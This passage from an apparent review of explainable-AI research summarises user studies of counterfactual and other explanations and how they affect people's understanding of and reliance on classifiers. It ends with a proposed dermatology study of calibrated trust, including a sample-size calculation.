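van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, measured what people did with a model's advice. Healthy volunteers imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose between a higher and a lower insulin dose than usual. A program advised them on the basis of facts such as the temperature, planned exercise and hours of sleep.

One group saw rules that put a counterfactual into words, for example that the program advised a lower dose below 10 degrees but would have advised a normal dose above 30. A second group saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been correct and one where different advice had been correct. A third group saw no explanation.

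The first experiment tested understanding in 45 people. After 18 practice cases, participants had to predict the program's advice in 30 new cases and name the fact that had decided it. The rules helped people name the deciding fact, but neither type of explanation made them significantly better at predicting the advice. People who had seen rules also felt they understood the program better, but how well people thought they understood it was essentially uncorrelated with how well they predicted its advice (r = −0.007).

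The second experiment, with 45 other people, tested how much participants relied on the program. The program was now right only two-thirds of the time, and participants received feedback during practice so that they could learn when it failed. In the test, both groups that saw explanations followed the program's advice more often than the group that saw none, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions.

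With about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in decisions. Excluding one participant, who had followed only a third of the advice, also affected the result. The finding still deserves attention because it fits an experiment described in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the model was wrong, they performed best with the explanations they liked and trusted least.

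Explanations can also improve reliance when they show where and why the AI might fail, according to evidence cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people who answer quiz questions together with AI. This supports Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser's idea of showing users the circumstances of failure. It also suggests that a counterfactual needs a clear label, such as "the classifier gets this person wrong", because users could take "the classifier would have changed its answer here" as a sign of competence.

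### Closest counterfactuals and plausible ones

These studies all compared counterfactuals with something else. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) instead tested whether plausible counterfactuals teach people more than close ones. The researchers expected the plausible ones to teach more, but the close ones did.

Participants played a game in which they fed aliens five kinds of plant. A good mixture made the pack grow and a bad one made it shrink. The hidden rule was that more of plant 2 helped, but only with the right amount of plant 4 or plant 5. After every second round, players saw mixtures that would have produced better results. One group saw the closest better mixtures, while the other saw "plausible" ones, which had to come from the model's training data.

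The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed data from 74. The group shown the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two of the 12 rounds, with effect sizes of 0.69 and 1.10, but the difference was not significant when averaged over the whole game. The groups gave the explanations similar ratings and were about equally good at naming the plants that mattered, so a survey alone would not have shown the effect.

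Kuhl and colleagues suggest that "plausible" meant nothing to the players. Nobody knows what aliens eat, so a mixture from the training data looked no more believable than any other. It also differed more from the player's own choice, which may have made it harder to see which change had helped. With photographs, by contrast, people can draw on a lifetime of experience.

The result is therefore weak evidence against plausible counterfactual images, especially since the changes in the closest counterfactuals are often invisible. But the game does show a drawback of plausible counterfactuals, which is that their larger changes are harder to learn from. An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing the plausible counterfactuals with the fewest visible changes.

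#### A range instead of a single case

People may learn more from seeing a range of values for each feature than from a single counterfactual. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from a model. They randomly assigned participants to see no explanation, the importance of each feature, a single counterfactual house, or a range of values for each feature.

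People who saw ranges made better estimates than people who saw no explanation. They also relied on the model more, choosing more often to let it estimate the price instead of doing it themselves. Single counterfactuals had no significant effect on either. But the differences between the types of explanation were not significant, so the study does not establish that ranges are better than single counterfactuals. When the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house, the effect on reliance disappeared.

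The model's estimates were generally better than people's own, so relying on it more was probably sensible on average. But the researchers did not report whether people relied on it less when its estimate was bad, so we can't tell whether their trust was calibrated. The study is still relevant to audits because an operating bound is also a range, and it gives some reason to tell users "check any photograph taken under a white sky" instead of showing them one image of a bleached cathedral.

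### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they compare counterfactuals with. Counterfactuals did far better than saliency maps in the pneumonia study, but no better on average than a plain grid of predictions in Two4Two. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) reports that counterfactuals helped people learn to recognise bird species. According to Delaney and colleagues, its 26 participants were right 77.8% of the time with counterfactuals, 74.3% with another type of explanation and 71.1% with none. Those differences are too small to be convincing with so few people.

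The task matters just as much. In the house price study, ranges helped while people could see them along with the model's estimate. When people later predicted the model's estimates for new houses on their own, no type of explanation made a significant difference. The insulin study had a similar result. The pneumonia study, which found the largest gains, let people look at the explanation while they predicted.

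It also matters whether people are judging the model or the image. Müller found that when people judged the model, for example by predicting its answers, saliency maps usually helped only if the model was wrong. When people classified the image with the model's help, the maps usually helped only if the model was right. Nobody has shown that counterfactuals follow this pattern, but the pattern would explain how the same explanation could help an auditor find errors and still lead a user to accept them.

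The ranking of explanations can reverse depending on which outcome is measured. In the pneumonia study, laypeople trusted the model more with counterfactuals than with LRP. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, participants agreed more strongly that their trust had increased after seeing which features had influenced the model (0.54, where 0 is neutral) than after seeing counterfactuals (0.37). Neither result shows which explanation led to better decisions. Researchers still rely heavily on ratings. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), for example, 167 people rated counterfactuals on qualities such as whether they were satisfying.

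#### Newer images

None of the image studies above used diffusion models, which often produce more realistic images. Ilanchezian and colleagues used them in a user study, but tested whether the images looked real, not whether laypeople understood a classifier.

*Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* uses diffusion counterfactuals to teach people to distinguish similar scientific categories. A review reproduced in *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted peer review, mentions a significant improvement in learning. This second-hand summary is weak evidence, and learning to tell two categories apart differs from learning when a classifier fails.

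Better images could prevent side effects such as the change in the Two4Two background. They might also make a model seem more competent than it is, because people may credit the classifier with the quality of the generator's images.

### What a test of calibrated trust would need

A test needs a task in which people cannot easily check the model's answer but can recognise the conditions under which it fails. Gender classification is unsuitable because people can see when the classifier is wrong. Classifying skin lesions would work better, because most people can't diagnose melanoma but can see that a photograph has a pink tint. In the dermatology audit, a pink tint lowered the risk that one classifier predicted.

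Participants could first study the results of an audit, then see new, real photographs without explanations. For each photograph, they would either accept the classifier's answer or give up a small part of their payment to get a dermatologist's. If the audit has worked, they will pay for the dermatologist mainly when the classifier is wrong.

The choice of groups determines what the study can show. At a minimum, it would need these:

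- People who learn only the classifier's overall accuracy.
- People who see ordinary photographs sorted by the classifier's score.
- People who read a written operating bound, such as "get a second opinion if the picture looks pink".
- People who see plausible counterfactuals, with the same number of images and the same amount of time as the group with sorted photographs.

The written bound may well be enough. In that case, auditors would still need counterfactuals to find the weakness, but users might not need to see them.

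The study should also include a classifier without the weakness. Its counterfactuals would show changes that ought to affect a diagnosis, such as an irregular pigment pattern. If people stopped trusting this classifier too, the counterfactuals would have made them suspicious of any model that changes its answer. To detect this, researchers must count how often people reject correct answers as well as how often they accept wrong ones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports these two errors separately. It also found that, in almost all settings, people accepted fewer wrong answers if they were shown arguments against the AI's answer when their trust was very high. An audit's counterfactuals could be used as these arguments when a user's photograph falls outside the operating bounds.

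Such a study would have to be much larger than most of those so far. Suppose people accept half of the classifier's wrong answers, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisions about wrong answers that they need in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.5 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

This assumes independent decisions, but some people accept nearly every answer and others almost none. If each person faces ten wrong answers and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the number of decisions needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 · 0.2 = 2.8, to about 1,076. That is 108 people per group, compared with about 15 in the insulin study.

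Showing each participant ten mistakes from a classifier with 91.7% accuracy would also take about 120 images, which makes for a long session. Researchers could raise the share of mistakes, as Mertes and colleagues did, but people who notice many errors may become more cautious than they would be in real use. It would be safer to keep the natural error rate and recruit more people to judge fewer images each.
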